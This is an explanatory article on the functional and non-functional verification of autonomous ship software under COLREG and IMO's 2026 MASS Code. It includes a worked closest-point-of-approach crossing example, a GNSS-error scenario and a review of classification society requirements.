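# Verifying autonomous ship software: correct behaviour and resistance to faults and attacks

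## What functional and non-functional verification mean for a ship

An autonomous ship carries software that can do some or all of the bridge officer's work, which includes keeping a look-out, judging whether another ship is on a collision course, and steering clear of it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls such a ship a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) and defines it as a ship which can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The term covers both a crewed cargo ship with one autonomous function and a vessel with nobody on board. In 2026 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* and invited governments to put it into effect on 1 July of that year. The Code is voluntary for now and applies to cargo ships. Under it, they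 must follow the 1972 regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREG), which determine which of two ships gives way and how.

A developer who wants approval for autonomous ship software has to show that the ship manoeuvres as COLREG requires, which is functional verification. The developer also has to show that the ship keeps doing so when a sensor fails, a message arrives late or somebody transmits a false signal, which is non-functional verification. The division is useful but less clear-cut than the names suggest.

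### From sensor to rudder

The software works as a chain that starts with the sensors, and an error at any link carries through to the rudder. Radar measures the range and bearing of other ships. Cameras help to tell a ferry from a buoy. Satellite positioning (GNSS, of which GPS is the best-known system) gives the ship's own position. Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which has no authentication. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, point out that AIS data can be late and noisy, and in crowded water may arrive too seldom to give a good picture of the traffic. Stach, Koch and colleagues, in *VerifAI*, a study for the German maritime authority, surveyed 18 systems on or near the market. All 18 relied on ordinary colour cameras, for which the maritime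 sector has no data standard like those for radar and AIS.

Next, the software fuses the sensor data into one traffic picture, a list of surrounding vessels with the position, course and speed of each. A ship detected by both radar and AIS must appear in that list only once. The collision-avoidance module then works out which vessels pose a risk, which rule applies, and what change of course or speed will resolve the encounter. Route execution turns the result into rudder and engine commands, then brings the ship back to its planned track. Finally, a human must be able to take over. Under the MASS Code, the means of override should be simple to operate, independent of the systems they control, and immediate in effect.

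IMO divides navigation along similar lines, into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring. Any of these functions may be autonomous while people do the rest, so a developer may have to verify only one.

Not all software divides into modules that can be tested separately. Waltz and Okhrin used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, to train a neural network that computes rudder angle directly from AIS data. It has no separate decision module for an outside tester to examine. Stach and colleagues want manufacturers to split their systems into components and state which output belongs to which input for each one. The auditing authority then feeds in data that the manufacturer did not use in development and measures how close the outputs come to the stated ones. This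 audit can be used on a neural network because it checks whether a component works, not how. An end-to-end network would count as one very large component, however, so the auditor would learn little from a failed test about where the fault lies.

### What the software must do, and how well

Functional requirements define what the software must do, and non-functional requirements define how well, how fast or under what disturbance it must do so. The vocabulary for both comes from the ISO/IEC 25000 family of software-quality standards, which IMO cites in a footnote to the MASS Code's chapter on software.

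The central document, ISO/IEC 25010, *Systems and software engineering* (current edition 2023), sorts product quality into nine characteristics. One of them, functional suitability, is about whether the product's functions meet users' needs under specified conditions. It includes functional correctness, the capability to give accurate results. In common usage, functional suitability is the functional part, and the other eight characteristics, including performance efficiency, reliability, security and safety (new in this edition), are the non-functional part.

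For a ship, typical functional requirements would be these:

- When a power-driven ship approaches from starboard on a collision course, own ship (the ship whose software is under test) keeps out of its way.
- When two power-driven ships meet head-on, own ship alters course to starboard.
- When conditions force a departure from the voyage plan, the system alerts the master.

Typical non-functional requirements for the same ship, with invented figures, would be:

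- The software issues a new course within two seconds of a radar update, with fifty ships in view.
- The loss of one radar does not interrupt collision avoidance.
- Nobody without authorisation can change the voyage plan.

Correctness has a looser meaning for machine learning. *Software engineering* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023), the extension for AI systems, notes that these systems do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances, because a certain error rate is normal for them. A requirement on a camera system therefore has to specify a rate, such as the share of small boats it detects at one mile, rather than just "detects small boats". ISO has released a draft second edition to replace the 2023 text.

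### Verification, validation and functional safety

The MASS Code distinguishes verification from validation, and IMO asks for both before approval. Verification is testing and evaluation to prove that the ship and its systems, including hardware and software, meet their technical requirements at a particular stage of development. Validation is testing and evaluation to prove that they are effective, dependable and safe in real operation, in normal, abnormal and adverse conditions. Suppose a requirement sets a minimum passing distance of half a mile. A simulator run in which the software keeps that distance verifies that it meets the requirement. If half a mile then turns out to be far too little for a ship of that size in a busy strait, the software has passed verification but failed validation, and the fault lies in the requirement.

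Functional safety is a different discipline from functional verification. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, which IMO cites for risk assessment as well as for software. Engineers who work to it identify a system's safety functions, such as an automatic stop when the ship loses both its position and its link to shore, each of which is there to prevent a particular harm. They then determine how likely each function is to fail when needed and reduce that likelihood through redundancy, diagnostics and disciplined development. Functional verification checks whether the system behaves correctly when nothing has broken. Software that mistakes a head-on meeting for a crossing can steer the wrong way even on flawless, triplicated hardware. The two disciplines overlap somewhat, since IEC 61508 also deals with failures caused by design mistakes, but a certificate of functional safety is not evidence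 that a ship's software applies the collision regulations correctly.

### The collision rules as a test specification

Conventional software has requirements written with testing in mind, but the most important requirements for an autonomous ship are in the collision regulations (COLREGs), which were written half a century ago for human officers. A test programme for collision avoidance has to cover at least Rules 5 to 8, on look-out, speed, risk and action, and Rules 13 to 17, on what each ship must do when two are in sight of each other.

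| Rule | Duty | Terms without a number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Look-out | Watch by sight, hearing and all available means | "proper" |
| 6 Safe speed | Keep to a speed that leaves time to act | "safe" |
| 7 Risk of collision | Assume a risk if the other ship's compass bearing stays steady | "appreciably", "scanty information" |
| 8 Action | Act positively and early, and pass at a safe distance | "ample time", "good seamanship", "safe distance" |
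| 13 Overtaking | The overtaking ship keeps clear | few; an angle defines overtaking |
| 14 Head-on | Both ships turn to starboard | "nearly reciprocal" |
| 15 Crossing | The ship with the other on its starboard side keeps clear and avoids crossing ahead | "if the circumstances of the case admit" |
| 16 Give-way ship | Keep well clear | "early and substantial" |
| 17 Stand-on ship | Hold course and speed; act if the other ship does not | the moment at which to act |

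Rule 2 stands above all of these. In the wording of the Irish Statute Book, complying with the rules does not excuse neglecting any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require, and immediate danger may make it necessary to depart from the rules. Porathe explains in *Safety of autonomous shipping* that at some point in a dangerous encounter a navigator has to stop following the rules and do whatever avoids the collision. The rules give no distance or time for that point, and they do not define good seamanship.

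Rule 8 of COLREG, as Portreath Harbour reproduces it from an official British notice, calls for action that is positive and "made in ample time". An experienced officer judges what that means from the size of the ship, the weather, the traffic and the room to manoeuvre, but testers need a number beforehand. *The Vagueness of COLREG versus Collision Avoidance Techniques* (2022), a review of the rules and of published algorithms, contrasts this with aviation, where regulators prescribe exact separations. Nearly all the algorithms likely to be used on ships maintain a minimum distance, which developers have had to choose themselves because no law specifies it. Ships from two companies may therefore meet at sea after passing tests based on different distances. The review concludes that virtually all existing methods comply with COLREG only in part.

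A further gap is that COLREG has no general ranking of its rules for cases where they conflict, although courts and textbooks recognise an implicit one. *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation* (Verma, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) describes a deep-draught tanker in a narrow channel that is at once stand-on under Rule 9 (narrow channels), give-way under Rule 15 and overtaking under Rule 13. According to the paper, almost all academic prototypes encode only Rules 8 and 13 to 17, because those are easy to express as geometry. A prototype can therefore pass all its own tests without being tested on look-out, safe speed or the judgement of risk.

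Even a dispute over the geometric rules can take years to settle. In March 2021 two bulk carriers, Kiveli and Afina I, collided south of Greece. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Monford Management Limited v Afina Navigation Limited* records that Kiveli turned to port and Afina I to starboard. The owners of Afina I argued that the ships had met head-on, so both should have turned to starboard. According to Deneys' *Crossing vs head-on collision situation explored*, Kiveli's owners argued that Afina I had always had Kiveli on its starboard side, so the ships were crossing and Afina I had to give way. After three days of evidence, the trial judge, sitting with a nautical assessor, found that the ships had met head-on and put 80% of the fault on Kiveli. Kiveli's owners appealed, and the Court of Appeal ruled in 2026, five years after the collision.

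Quadrant Chambers' *Head on or crossing situation* (2026), a note by two barristers, calls the ruling on the collision between Kiveli and Afina I the court's first to deal directly with the meaning of Rule 14. The ruling confirms that Rule 14 takes precedence over Rule 15, and that a head-on situation can exist even if one ship cannot see both of the other's sidelights. The court also rejected the argument that a head-on encounter becomes a crossing once the courses have diverged somewhat. Software that reclassifies the encounter every second from the current geometry would make the switch the court rejected. The judges left open whether the description of lights in Rule 14(b) defines a head-on situation or only gives an example of one, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Kiveli collision with Afina I* points out, so any pass criterion for "nearly reciprocal" is still partly a guess.

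### A crossing encounter, worked through

Own ship heads north at 12 knots. The target ship (any other ship in the encounter) is 3 nautical miles east and 3 north of it and heads west at 12 knots. Both have engines, the visibility is good and the water is open.

The standard measure of risk is the closest point of approach, the smallest distance the two ships will reach if both hold course and speed. Let the first coordinate run east and the second north, in nautical miles and hours. Only the target's position **r** and velocity **w** relative to own ship matter:

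**r** = (3, 3)

**w** = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12)

After t hours the relative position is **r** + t**w**, so the square of the distance is

D²(t) = **r**·**r** + 2t(**r**·**w**) + t²(**w**·**w**)

This is a parabola in t. Its slope, 2(**r**·**w**) + 2t(**w**·**w**), is zero at the time of closest approach, and putting that time back into the relative position gives the distance:

t_CPA = −(**r**·**w**) / (**w**·**w**)

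d_CPA = |**r** + t_CPA **w**|

Here **r**·**w** = −36 − 36 = −72 and **w**·**w** = 144 + 144 = 288. The time is 72/288 = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes. The relative position at that time is (3 − 3, 3 − 3) = (0, 0), so the distance is zero miles and the ships collide. A negative time would mean the ships are already moving apart. If both have the same course and speed, **w** is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the program has to catch this case.

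An officer without a computer would reach the same conclusion from compass bearings. The two components of the relative position stay equal until both reach zero, so the target remains on a bearing of 045 degrees. Under Rule 7, a bearing that does not appreciably change means risk of collision. Own ship has the target on its starboard side, so it must give way under Rule 15 and should avoid crossing ahead. The target has own ship on its port side and must at first hold course and speed under Rule 17.

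If own ship turns 60 degrees to starboard at once, 15 minutes before the collision, the same formulas show it passing behind the target at a distance of 2.1 miles. If it waits until 10 minutes are left, the distance is 1.4 miles, and with 5 minutes left it is 0.7 miles. (A real ship needs time to turn, especially one like the 320-metre tanker that Waltz and Okhrin simulate, so the true distances would be smaller.) All three manoeuvres avoid the collision and go the right way, but whether they came "in ample time" depends on the passing distance the tester requires. All three pass if the limit is half a mile, but the last fails if it is a mile. Neither limit has a basis in COLREG. Every percentage of "COLREG-compliant" encounters in the literature depends on a choice of this kind, so two such percentages are comparable only if the choices were the same.

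### A false position, and two views of robustness

Suppose that in the same encounter own ship's GNSS receiver gives a position one mile south of the true one. AIS messages carry the target's absolute position, so when the software subtracts own ship's position from it, the target appears a mile too far north, at (3, 4). The formulas then give a closest approach of 0.7 miles, with the target passing ahead. A program with a half-mile limit holds its course, and the ships collide a quarter of an hour after the start.

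Taken alone, the decision module did nothing wrong. Holding course was the expected output for the input it received, and the module would pass a component test of the kind that Stach and colleagues propose. But the ship as a whole plainly violated Rule 15. Radar could have helped, since it measures range and bearing from the ship itself, and a false GNSS position does not affect those measurements. The fusion software would then have had two conflicting positions for the same target. Rule 7, as summarised on IMO's *COLREG* page, calls for the use of all available means and forbids assumptions based on scanty information. For a ship, cross-checking one sensor against another is therefore arguably part of the rule itself, even though it looks like a non-functional concern. Timing is also part of correct behaviour, because an otherwise correct turn that the computer orders too late does not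 comply with Rule 8.

One of two ways to deal with this is to treat robustness as a separate property. The MASS Code lists it as a separate principle alongside reliability, fault tolerance and cybersecurity, and ISO/IEC 25059 classifies it under reliability. One argument for this view is that robustness and functional correctness can trade off against each other, as ISO/IEC notes. A fusion algorithm that gives less weight to sensor readings will withstand more false signals, but it may also react later to true ones. This trade-off is hard to describe if both properties are treated as a single quantity. The practical work also differs, because jamming receivers requires different skills and equipment from scripting encounters.

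The other view is that robustness is correct function over a wider set of inputs. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) argue in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that once a system makes its own decisions, its fault tolerance, resilience and robustness depend on those decisions, so engineers have to translate these requirements into functional ones and verify them that way. The wording of ISO/IEC 25059 supports this view despite how the standard classifies robustness. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system keeps its functional correctness "under any circumstances", including adversarial and invalid inputs. Ordinary functional verification shows that the ship behaves correctly in every encounter in a given set when its data are accurate. Robustness then means that the ship behaves correctly in all those encounters under every disturbance in a second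 set, with the tester judging its behaviour against the true situation rather than what the sensors reported.

For testing, the second view is more useful because someone has to write down the disturbances and the expected response. The requirement "The software shall be robust against GNSS errors" has no pass mark. A version with one would be "With its own position wrong by up to one mile for up to ten minutes, the ship shall still give way as Rule 15 requires, or detect the error, alert the master and enter a fallback state." A fallback state is a predefined condition, such as holding position, for a ship that can no longer stay within its approved limits.

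Leahy and colleagues acknowledge that the translation has limits. Engineers have less practice in specifying reasonable behaviour for situations where the desired behaviour cannot be achieved. It is also unclear how to verify that a system's internal picture of its surroundings is accurate, and in the example that picture was wrong. Finally, no list of disturbances is complete, so nobody can test a ship under "any circumstances". Passing with errors of up to one mile does not show that a ship can handle an error of two.

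## What regulators and classification societies ask to see

Somebody must have the authority to accept the distance in a requirement such as "pass at half a mile or more". IMO left nearly all figures of this kind open in the MASS Code. The Code sets out which documents a developer submits, what the tests should cover and how approval proceeds. The developer agrees the criteria with the flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies (called the "Administration" in the Code). Classification societies set technical rules for ships and certify them, often on behalf of flag states. They supply some of the missing detail, mainly on software development and network security.

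### Which ships the Code covers

IMO adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111). It covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the 1974 convention on the safety of life at sea. In practice these are ships on international voyages and, according to a notice by the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), of 500 gross tonnage or more. The Code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. It also excludes passenger ships, so operators of autonomous ferries have to rely on national law.

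The Code applies to a ship of the right type only if the flag state considers compliance with the existing instruments impracticable or insufficient. The technology must also augment or replace work that the crew would otherwise do, so more automation alone is not enough. "Augment" is broad, and under the Code, control actions include everything from acquiring information to carrying out a decision. The Code could therefore cover a ship with a program that tracks other ships and proposes a new course to the officer on watch, or exclude it, depending on the flag state.

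### Five steps to approval

The approval process in the Code has five steps.

1. **Preliminary design development.** The developer writes a concept of operations, which describes the ship, its autonomous functions and the limits within which it will work. A high-level risk assessment accompanies it, together with a first draft of the approval basis, the requirements against which the flag state will judge the ship.
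2. **Preliminary design approval.** The developer assesses the risks of every function that autonomy or remote control affects. A further document shows which tasks fall to people and which to machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The last item is a verification and validation plan, which the flag state has to approve.
3. **Testing, simulation and other methods.** The developer sends the flag state each test procedure in advance, and afterwards a report that links the results to the design documents and the plan.
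4. **Final approval.** The developer explains why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one and states that it complies with the approval basis. Testing has to be complete before the initial survey, the inspection on which the certificate depends.
5. **Operation.** Conditions set during approval stay in force. If a change alters the concept of operations, the developer repeats the affected part of the risk assessment. The Code gives the example of a remote operations centre that has approval to control one ship and takes on a second.

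The steps can overlap, and a flag state may accept a different process. A pass mark such as the half mile in the crossing example would normally be set in the second step. By the end of that step, IMO expects the design to be clear enough to set testable performance criteria.

The criteria should ensure the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", but the Code does not quantify that level. A flag state could take it to mean the accident rate of crewed ships or the conduct of a competent officer in a given encounter. The choice would change the evidence needed, because an accident rate takes years of operating data to establish, while conduct in an encounter can be compared in a simulator.

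### Eight matters for the test plan

Annex 1 of the Code lists eight matters that the verification and validation plan should consider. The sorting and examples in this table do not come from IMO.

| Matter in the plan | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk functions and components from the risk assessment | Both | Collision avoidance, and the link from computer to rudder |
| Boundary conditions, safety requirements and constraints | Mostly functional | Smallest passing distance at the highest permitted speed |
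| Cybersecurity features that protect safety-critical components | Non-functional | Rejecting a voyage plan from an unauthorised sender |
| Incorrect and unexpected inputs, input sequences and timing | Non-functional | Own position wrong by a mile, or a radar update ten seconds late |
| Reaction to faults and failures | Non-functional | Loss of one radar in the middle of a turn |
| Fail-safe modes and fallback states | Non-functional cause, functional response | Holding position after the shore link fails |
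| Operational procedures for the tests | Neither | Who may abort a run, and how |
| No additional hazards from the tests | Neither | A target ship whose crew can break off a collision course |

Half of the eight items are about disturbances, and the last two are about how to run the tests. None mentions an encounter with another ship. Functional verification falls under the plan's general purpose, which is to describe how the developer will verify the autonomous and remote functions, and under the Code's chapter on navigation. A plan could therefore cover sensor failures at length under these headings and contain little about which way the ship turns. Verma and colleagues found that most academic prototypes have the opposite weakness, because they encode the geometric rules and little else.

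The item on incorrect inputs would cover the false GNSS position that led to a collision in the earlier example. It does not specify how large an error the ship must withstand or for how long, so the developer has to propose those figures. It also does not distinguish between a faulty receiver and an attacker. The item on faults is poorly worded. As printed, it refers to the reaction of "the system-to-system faults and failures", which presumably means the system's reaction to its own faults. Taken literally, it would mean faults that one system passes to another, such as a false track that the fusion software sends to the collision-avoidance module, so a careful plan covers both.

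Under the Code, the risk assessment should also cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, not only single faults, and the number of independent safeguards should be proportional to the risk. GNSS jamming is one such event, because it can deprive a ship of its position and corrupt the AIS reports of nearby ships at the same time.

Fallback states require the most explanation, because IMO uses two sets of limits. Each autonomous system has an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it can work as intended. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope. The consequences then escalate as follows:

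- If one system leaves its design domain but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state and may continue.
- If the ship leaves its envelope, it enters a predefined fallback state.
- If even the fallback state does not hold, a contingency plan takes over.
- A ship that is outside its envelope but has not reached a fallback state is in an unsafe state.

Each of these transitions can be tested, and the Code requires that the fallback response be testable. The transitions work only if the system can detect that it has left its design domain. An anemometer can detect when the wind exceeds a limit, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a camera system can detect when there are too many small boats in view, because it must also detect when it is missing some of them.

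### Principles for systems and software

Chapters 9 and 10 of the Code contain the non-functional requirements in their most general form. Chapter 9 covers whole systems, including hardware. These systems should be robust enough to operate effectively in adverse conditions. They should also be reliable, meaning that they perform their functions for the period the manufacturer specifies, up to the next scheduled maintenance. The chapter sets no maximum failure rate.

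The Code provides that redundant subsystems should keep the ship's functions going after component failures, including systematic failures, which result from inadequate work processes, and systemic failures, which result from flaws in the structure of the whole system. A second identical radar protects against a broken radar, but a second computer running the same collision-avoidance program does not protect against a mistake in that program, because both computers will make it. Taken seriously, the provision therefore calls for a second system of a different design or a person who can step in, although the Code does not spell this out.

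Under the Code, systems should recover from failures and continue at reduced performance, which the chapter on system design calls a "fallback state". But under the Code's definitions, a ship that continues within its envelope at reduced performance is in a degraded state. The definitions are the safer guide for someone writing a test for the loss of one radar, who needs to know whether the ship would continue its voyage (degraded state) or stop or hold position (fallback state).

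Chapter 9 lists detailed simulation and testing of components, their integration and the complete system. Remote operators should take part in validation in realistic scenarios before certification. The chapter also requires data logs detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, stored for at least 30 days, which is one of the few numbers in the Code. With such logs, an investigator could establish whether a ship turned late because of late detection of the other vessel or because of a decision to wait.

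Chapter 10 is about software. The software should have an explicit design domain, and the developer should test its reliability and robustness over its whole life rather than once before delivery. A few of the principles are hard to turn into tests:

- **Explainability.** The software should be explainable "for all decision-making processes". Read strictly, this would rule out a neural network that computes a rudder angle straight from AIS data, like the one Waltz and Okhrin trained. The following sentence is milder and refers to personnel with an appropriate understanding of the technology, its data sources and its design. A flag state could accept good documentation under the second sentence and refuse the same network under the first.
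- **Unintended bias.** The Code has one sentence on bias and no definition. For a camera system it might mean that the training images contained many container ships and few wooden fishing boats, so that the system overlooks the boats.
- **Controllability.** People on board or ashore should be able to take over within a time that minimises risk. How many seconds that is depends on the ship and the encounter, and also on how closely the operator was following the situation beforehand.

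Developers may use software quality standards to show that they follow these principles, but the Code does not prescribe one.

### The navigation chapter has no scenarios and no pass mark

Chapter 16 covers the safety of navigation and is the nearest the Code comes to functional requirements for collision avoidance. It belongs to a part of the Code that IMO built in three layers, with a goal, functional requirements that serve the goal, and "expected performances" that show how a ship can meet each requirement. For collision avoidance, the functional requirement is a means to take action in accordance with COLREG to prevent collisions, groundings and allisions (contact with a fixed object). The three expected performances are:

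- Decisions to change course or speed are timely and within safe operating limits.
- Any action rests on an assessment of the risk and of what is necessary to avoid it.
- The action does not create another situation with an intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the marine environment.

"Timely" replaces COLREG's "ample time" but is no more precise. IMO defines intolerable risk as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which does not help either. The third item is more useful because it implies tests with more than two ships. A turn to starboard that clears one vessel but puts own ship on a collision course with another would fail that item.

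The chapter does not list encounters that every ship must handle. It sets no passing distance, minimum number of test runs or acceptable failure rate. The Code also leaves the developer to set limits of operation. Its example of a traffic limit for the concept of operations is "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles".

Testers can directly check two further requirements in Chapter 16. If the autonomous navigation system fails, the ship should still be able to operate safely by other means. People should also be able to override the system from every location where somebody can control navigation. For example, a test can establish whether the override works when the autonomous computer has frozen.

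### Simulation, trials and provisional certificates

Part of the evidence may come from simulation. The Code recommends verifying the control system with simulations or model tests before full-scale testing, but simulation should not replace full-scale testing. Developers can simulate far more encounters than they could stage with real ships, so in practice only a small share of the functional evidence will come from sea trials. The Code does not specify how large that share should be or how to select the encounters to repeat at sea.

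This rule is in tension with the last item in the table, that tests should not introduce additional hazards. Encounters that leave the ship very little time or room are the most informative, but also the most dangerous to stage with real vessels. Trials will therefore tend to cover easy encounters. A flag state that wants harder ones can ask for a small or virtual target in place of a second ship, but the Code does not require it to.

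Full-scale tests also raise a practical problem, because a ship would need to operate at sea before it had the certificate that allows it to. Provisional certificates solve this. The flag state may issue one before the full-scale test if three conditions hold:

- The developer has tested and verified the individual systems.
- The flag state has reviewed and accepted any simulation results.
- The design documents reflect the results, and the flag state has approved them.

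The certificate limits the tests to a stated period and area. The ship should also have extra safeguards during testing, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. For example, a ship that will eventually sail without a crew might have one on board for the trials.

The adopted text assigns the issuing of these certificates to the Administration, which in SOLAS is the flag state. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records a view that the draft left it unclear whether the flag state or the coastal state would issue them. The adopted provisions on provisional certificates do not mention the coastal state. Many test areas will nevertheless lie in a coastal state's waters, and the same report records one state's insistence on its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, so a developer would do well to consult both the flag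 state and the coastal state.

### When the software changes

Autonomous ship software may change every month, while a conventional ship changes little between surveys. The Code has annual, intermediate and renewal surveys like those for other ships, and adds a survey after any major repair, renewal or modification of the autonomous or remotely operated systems. Such work may include updates that could affect the compatibility, security or stability of any software system.

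All three of those qualities are non-functional. Suppose a developer retrains the collision-avoidance network on new data. The program has the same interfaces, is no easier to attack and never crashes, but in some crossings the ship now turns two minutes later than before. On a narrow reading, this update affects none of the three qualities. A surveyor could still rely on the general reference to major modifications, since IMO does not present its list as complete. The concept of operations is also due for re-evaluation whenever software changes. But the Code gives no criterion for deciding whether a change is major, and it does not mention regression testing (repeating earlier tests to check whether an update has broken anything). The developer and the flag state would do well to agree on both in the approval basis.

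### Goals instead of numbers

IMO intended the Code to be goal-based and technology-neutral, partly to avoid regulatory barriers to new technology. Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a working group on autonomous ships at the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology (IMarEST), defends this approach in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*. Maritime autonomy ranges from small survey vessels to large remotely operated ships, and Talbot thinks the technology is changing too fast for rules based on particular technical solutions. The Code also could not usefully set a single passing distance for collision avoidance, because one large enough to be safe in the open ocean would be unworkable in a busy strait and would stop ships from entering port.

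The objection is that figures still have to be set, now by many different people who may not agree. Talbot sees a risk of fragmentation if every operator, supplier, classification society and regulator translates the Code into its own framework. The design domain is the best example, because almost every other requirement depends on it. Somebody has to decide which environmental parameters define the domain's boundary, how the vessel detects that it is approaching it, and what evidence shows that the fallback behaviour is safe.

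In the crossing example, one flag state could accept half a mile and another could insist on a mile, so the same late turn would pass under the first flag and fail under the second. The Code partly anticipates such differences. A certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new flag state should issue another only when it is fully satisfied that the ship complies. Flag states also differ in expertise, and in the committee's debate IMO noted that many developing countries lack the technical staff and institutions to oversee such ships effectively. Owners might then be tempted to register under the least demanding flag, a familiar problem in shipping. However, the Code has been in effect for only five months, so this objection rests on its text, not on a record of conflicting approvals.

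Talbot proposes a common engineering interpretation independent of any one vendor. For each requirement, it would trace the intention of the Code to the functions that serve it, the evidence that supports the claim, and the people who supply and accept that evidence. This would keep the goal-based structure and at least make two approvals comparable, but it would not settle who is right about the half mile.

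### What classification societies test

A flag state may authorise another organisation to issue the Code's certificates, and for most merchant ships that organisation is a classification society. The largest societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which has twelve members according to *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary of the May session by the Norwegian society DNV. IACS publishes unified requirements, which are minimum rules that its members include in their own. IMO refers to three of them, E22, E26 and E27, in footnotes to the Code, so approval under the Code does not depend on meeting them, but a new ship classed by an IACS member must meet them under that society's rules.

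**E22** covers computer-based systems and sorts them by the consequences of failure. A failure in the lowest category is not dangerous, one in the middle category could eventually become dangerous, and one in the highest could be dangerous immediately. Steering and propulsion control are typically in the highest category. For the upper two categories, the supplier develops the software under a documented quality plan, then runs a factory acceptance test with the classification society's surveyor present. The installed system is then tested on board, first alone and then together with the systems it exchanges data with. These onboard tests cover normal operation and the response to failures. Changes to software in service must follow a controlled procedure.

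These tests are useful evidence that a command from the computer reaches the rudder and that a broken cable raises an alarm, but they include no encounters with other ships. E22 also excludes the navigation equipment that SOLAS requires, such as radar, which has its own performance and type-approval standards. An autonomous navigation system takes its data from that equipment and sends commands to systems that E22 covers, so a developer has to use both sets of rules to trace a turn from sensor to rudder.

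**E26** covers the cyber resilience of the whole ship and is addressed mainly to the shipyard or other company that integrates the systems. Its five parts are identifying the ship's systems, protecting them, detecting incidents, responding and recovering. The integrator keeps an inventory of hardware and software, divides the networks into security zones and writes a test procedure, which it carries out with a surveyor present before delivery. The tests include flooding a network with traffic to see whether its protection works. The ship must also be able to isolate parts of its network and fall back after an incident to a minimal-risk condition, which resembles a fallback state under the MASS Code.

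**E27** applies the same idea to individual systems and addresses their suppliers. It lists 30 security capabilities, such as identifying users, logging events, restoring backups and setting outputs to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. A system that communicates with untrusted networks needs 11 more. The supplier demonstrates these capabilities by following a test procedure that the society has approved.

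E26 and E27 cover access to the ship's computers and networks, so they would help against an intruder who tries to change the voyage plan. A false GNSS signal comes in through the antenna and looks like ordinary data, so a ship can have all 41 capabilities and still accept it. IMO's MASS Code has a similar gap. It requires data on the ship's communication links to come from authenticated sources, but this provision covers the connection between the ship and its remote operations centre, not the AIS messages that other ships broadcast. The test plan therefore has to include spoofed GNSS and AIS data as incorrect inputs.

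Under the Code, there should be a means of detecting a breach of the remote operations centre early and a separate mechanism for cutting off communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state until a secure centre or another control location can take over. A developer can test this sequence from beginning to end.

### Class rules for autonomy

Several societies have also written rules or guidance for autonomous functions. DNV first published a class guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2018. It later added the AROS class notations, which came into force in 2025. Class notations are labels in a ship's class certificate that show which optional rules the ship meets. The AROS notations distinguish functions such as navigation and engineering, so a notation for engineering does not cover collision avoidance. They also distinguish the degree of autonomy, from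 decision support to full autonomy, and whether control is on board, ashore or shared.

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) issued a guide to autonomous and remote control functions in 2021, with separate notations for the two. The Japanese society ClassNK published guidelines on automated and autonomous operation in 2020. Like the Code, all three societies start from a concept of operations and a risk assessment. The tests are based on these, so two ships with the same notation may have been tested in different encounters. To compare the ships, a reader needs the test plan as well as the certificate.

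Press releases about autonomous ships often mention an **approval in principle**. A classification society grants one to an early design after reviewing it against the relevant rules and finding no obvious obstacle to later approval. There may be no finished software to test at that stage, so the approval is evidence about a concept on paper, not about how a ship behaves. It is roughly comparable to the first step of the Code and the beginning of the second.

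### Naval and small craft

Much of the current activity in autonomous vessels involves survey boats, workboats and naval craft, which the Code does not cover. COLREG does cover them, because it applies to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate, whatever their size or owner. A seven-metre survey boat must therefore comply with COLREG just as a tanker must, although different bodies ask for the evidence.

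IMO invites governments to apply the Code to cargo vessels below 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. Some countries also have their own rules. The third edition of the United Kingdom's Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, covers workboats under 24 metres long and has an annex for remotely operated vessels with nobody on board. A 2020 circular from Norway's maritime authority sets out what an owner must document to operate with a reduced crew or none. The circular builds on the same IMO guidelines for alternative designs as the IMO Code's approval process.

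A navy generally answers to its own government's safety authority, not to a civilian flag administration, but it can choose to adopt outside rules. Lloyd's Register, the British classification society, published a goal-based code for unmanned marine systems in 2017 that suits both naval and commercial craft. IACS offers E26 as non-binding guidance for warships and for cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage. A naval programme that follows such documents may produce evidence much like a merchant ship's, but outsiders can seldom check it.

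### The timetable to 2032

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the official schedule. Work on a mandatory version of the Code is due in 2028, drawing on experience with the voluntary one. IMO expects to adopt the mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, though it may revisit that target.

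Governments and industry report how the Code works in practice during an "experience-building phase" between the two versions. The committee agreed to this phase in May, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for it. The task passed to the committee's next session, which will take place from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). So as of early December, there is no agreed format for reporting test results. The working group's draft instructions for the session include a reporting template, with data fields and formats, and specifications for a shared data repository.

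The Republic of Korea suggested dividing the phase into three stages, modelled on IMO's earlier experience with ballast water rules. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea asked for standardised data collection and strict deadlines. Others warned against overburdening those who report, or wanted the quality of the rules to come before the 2030 date.

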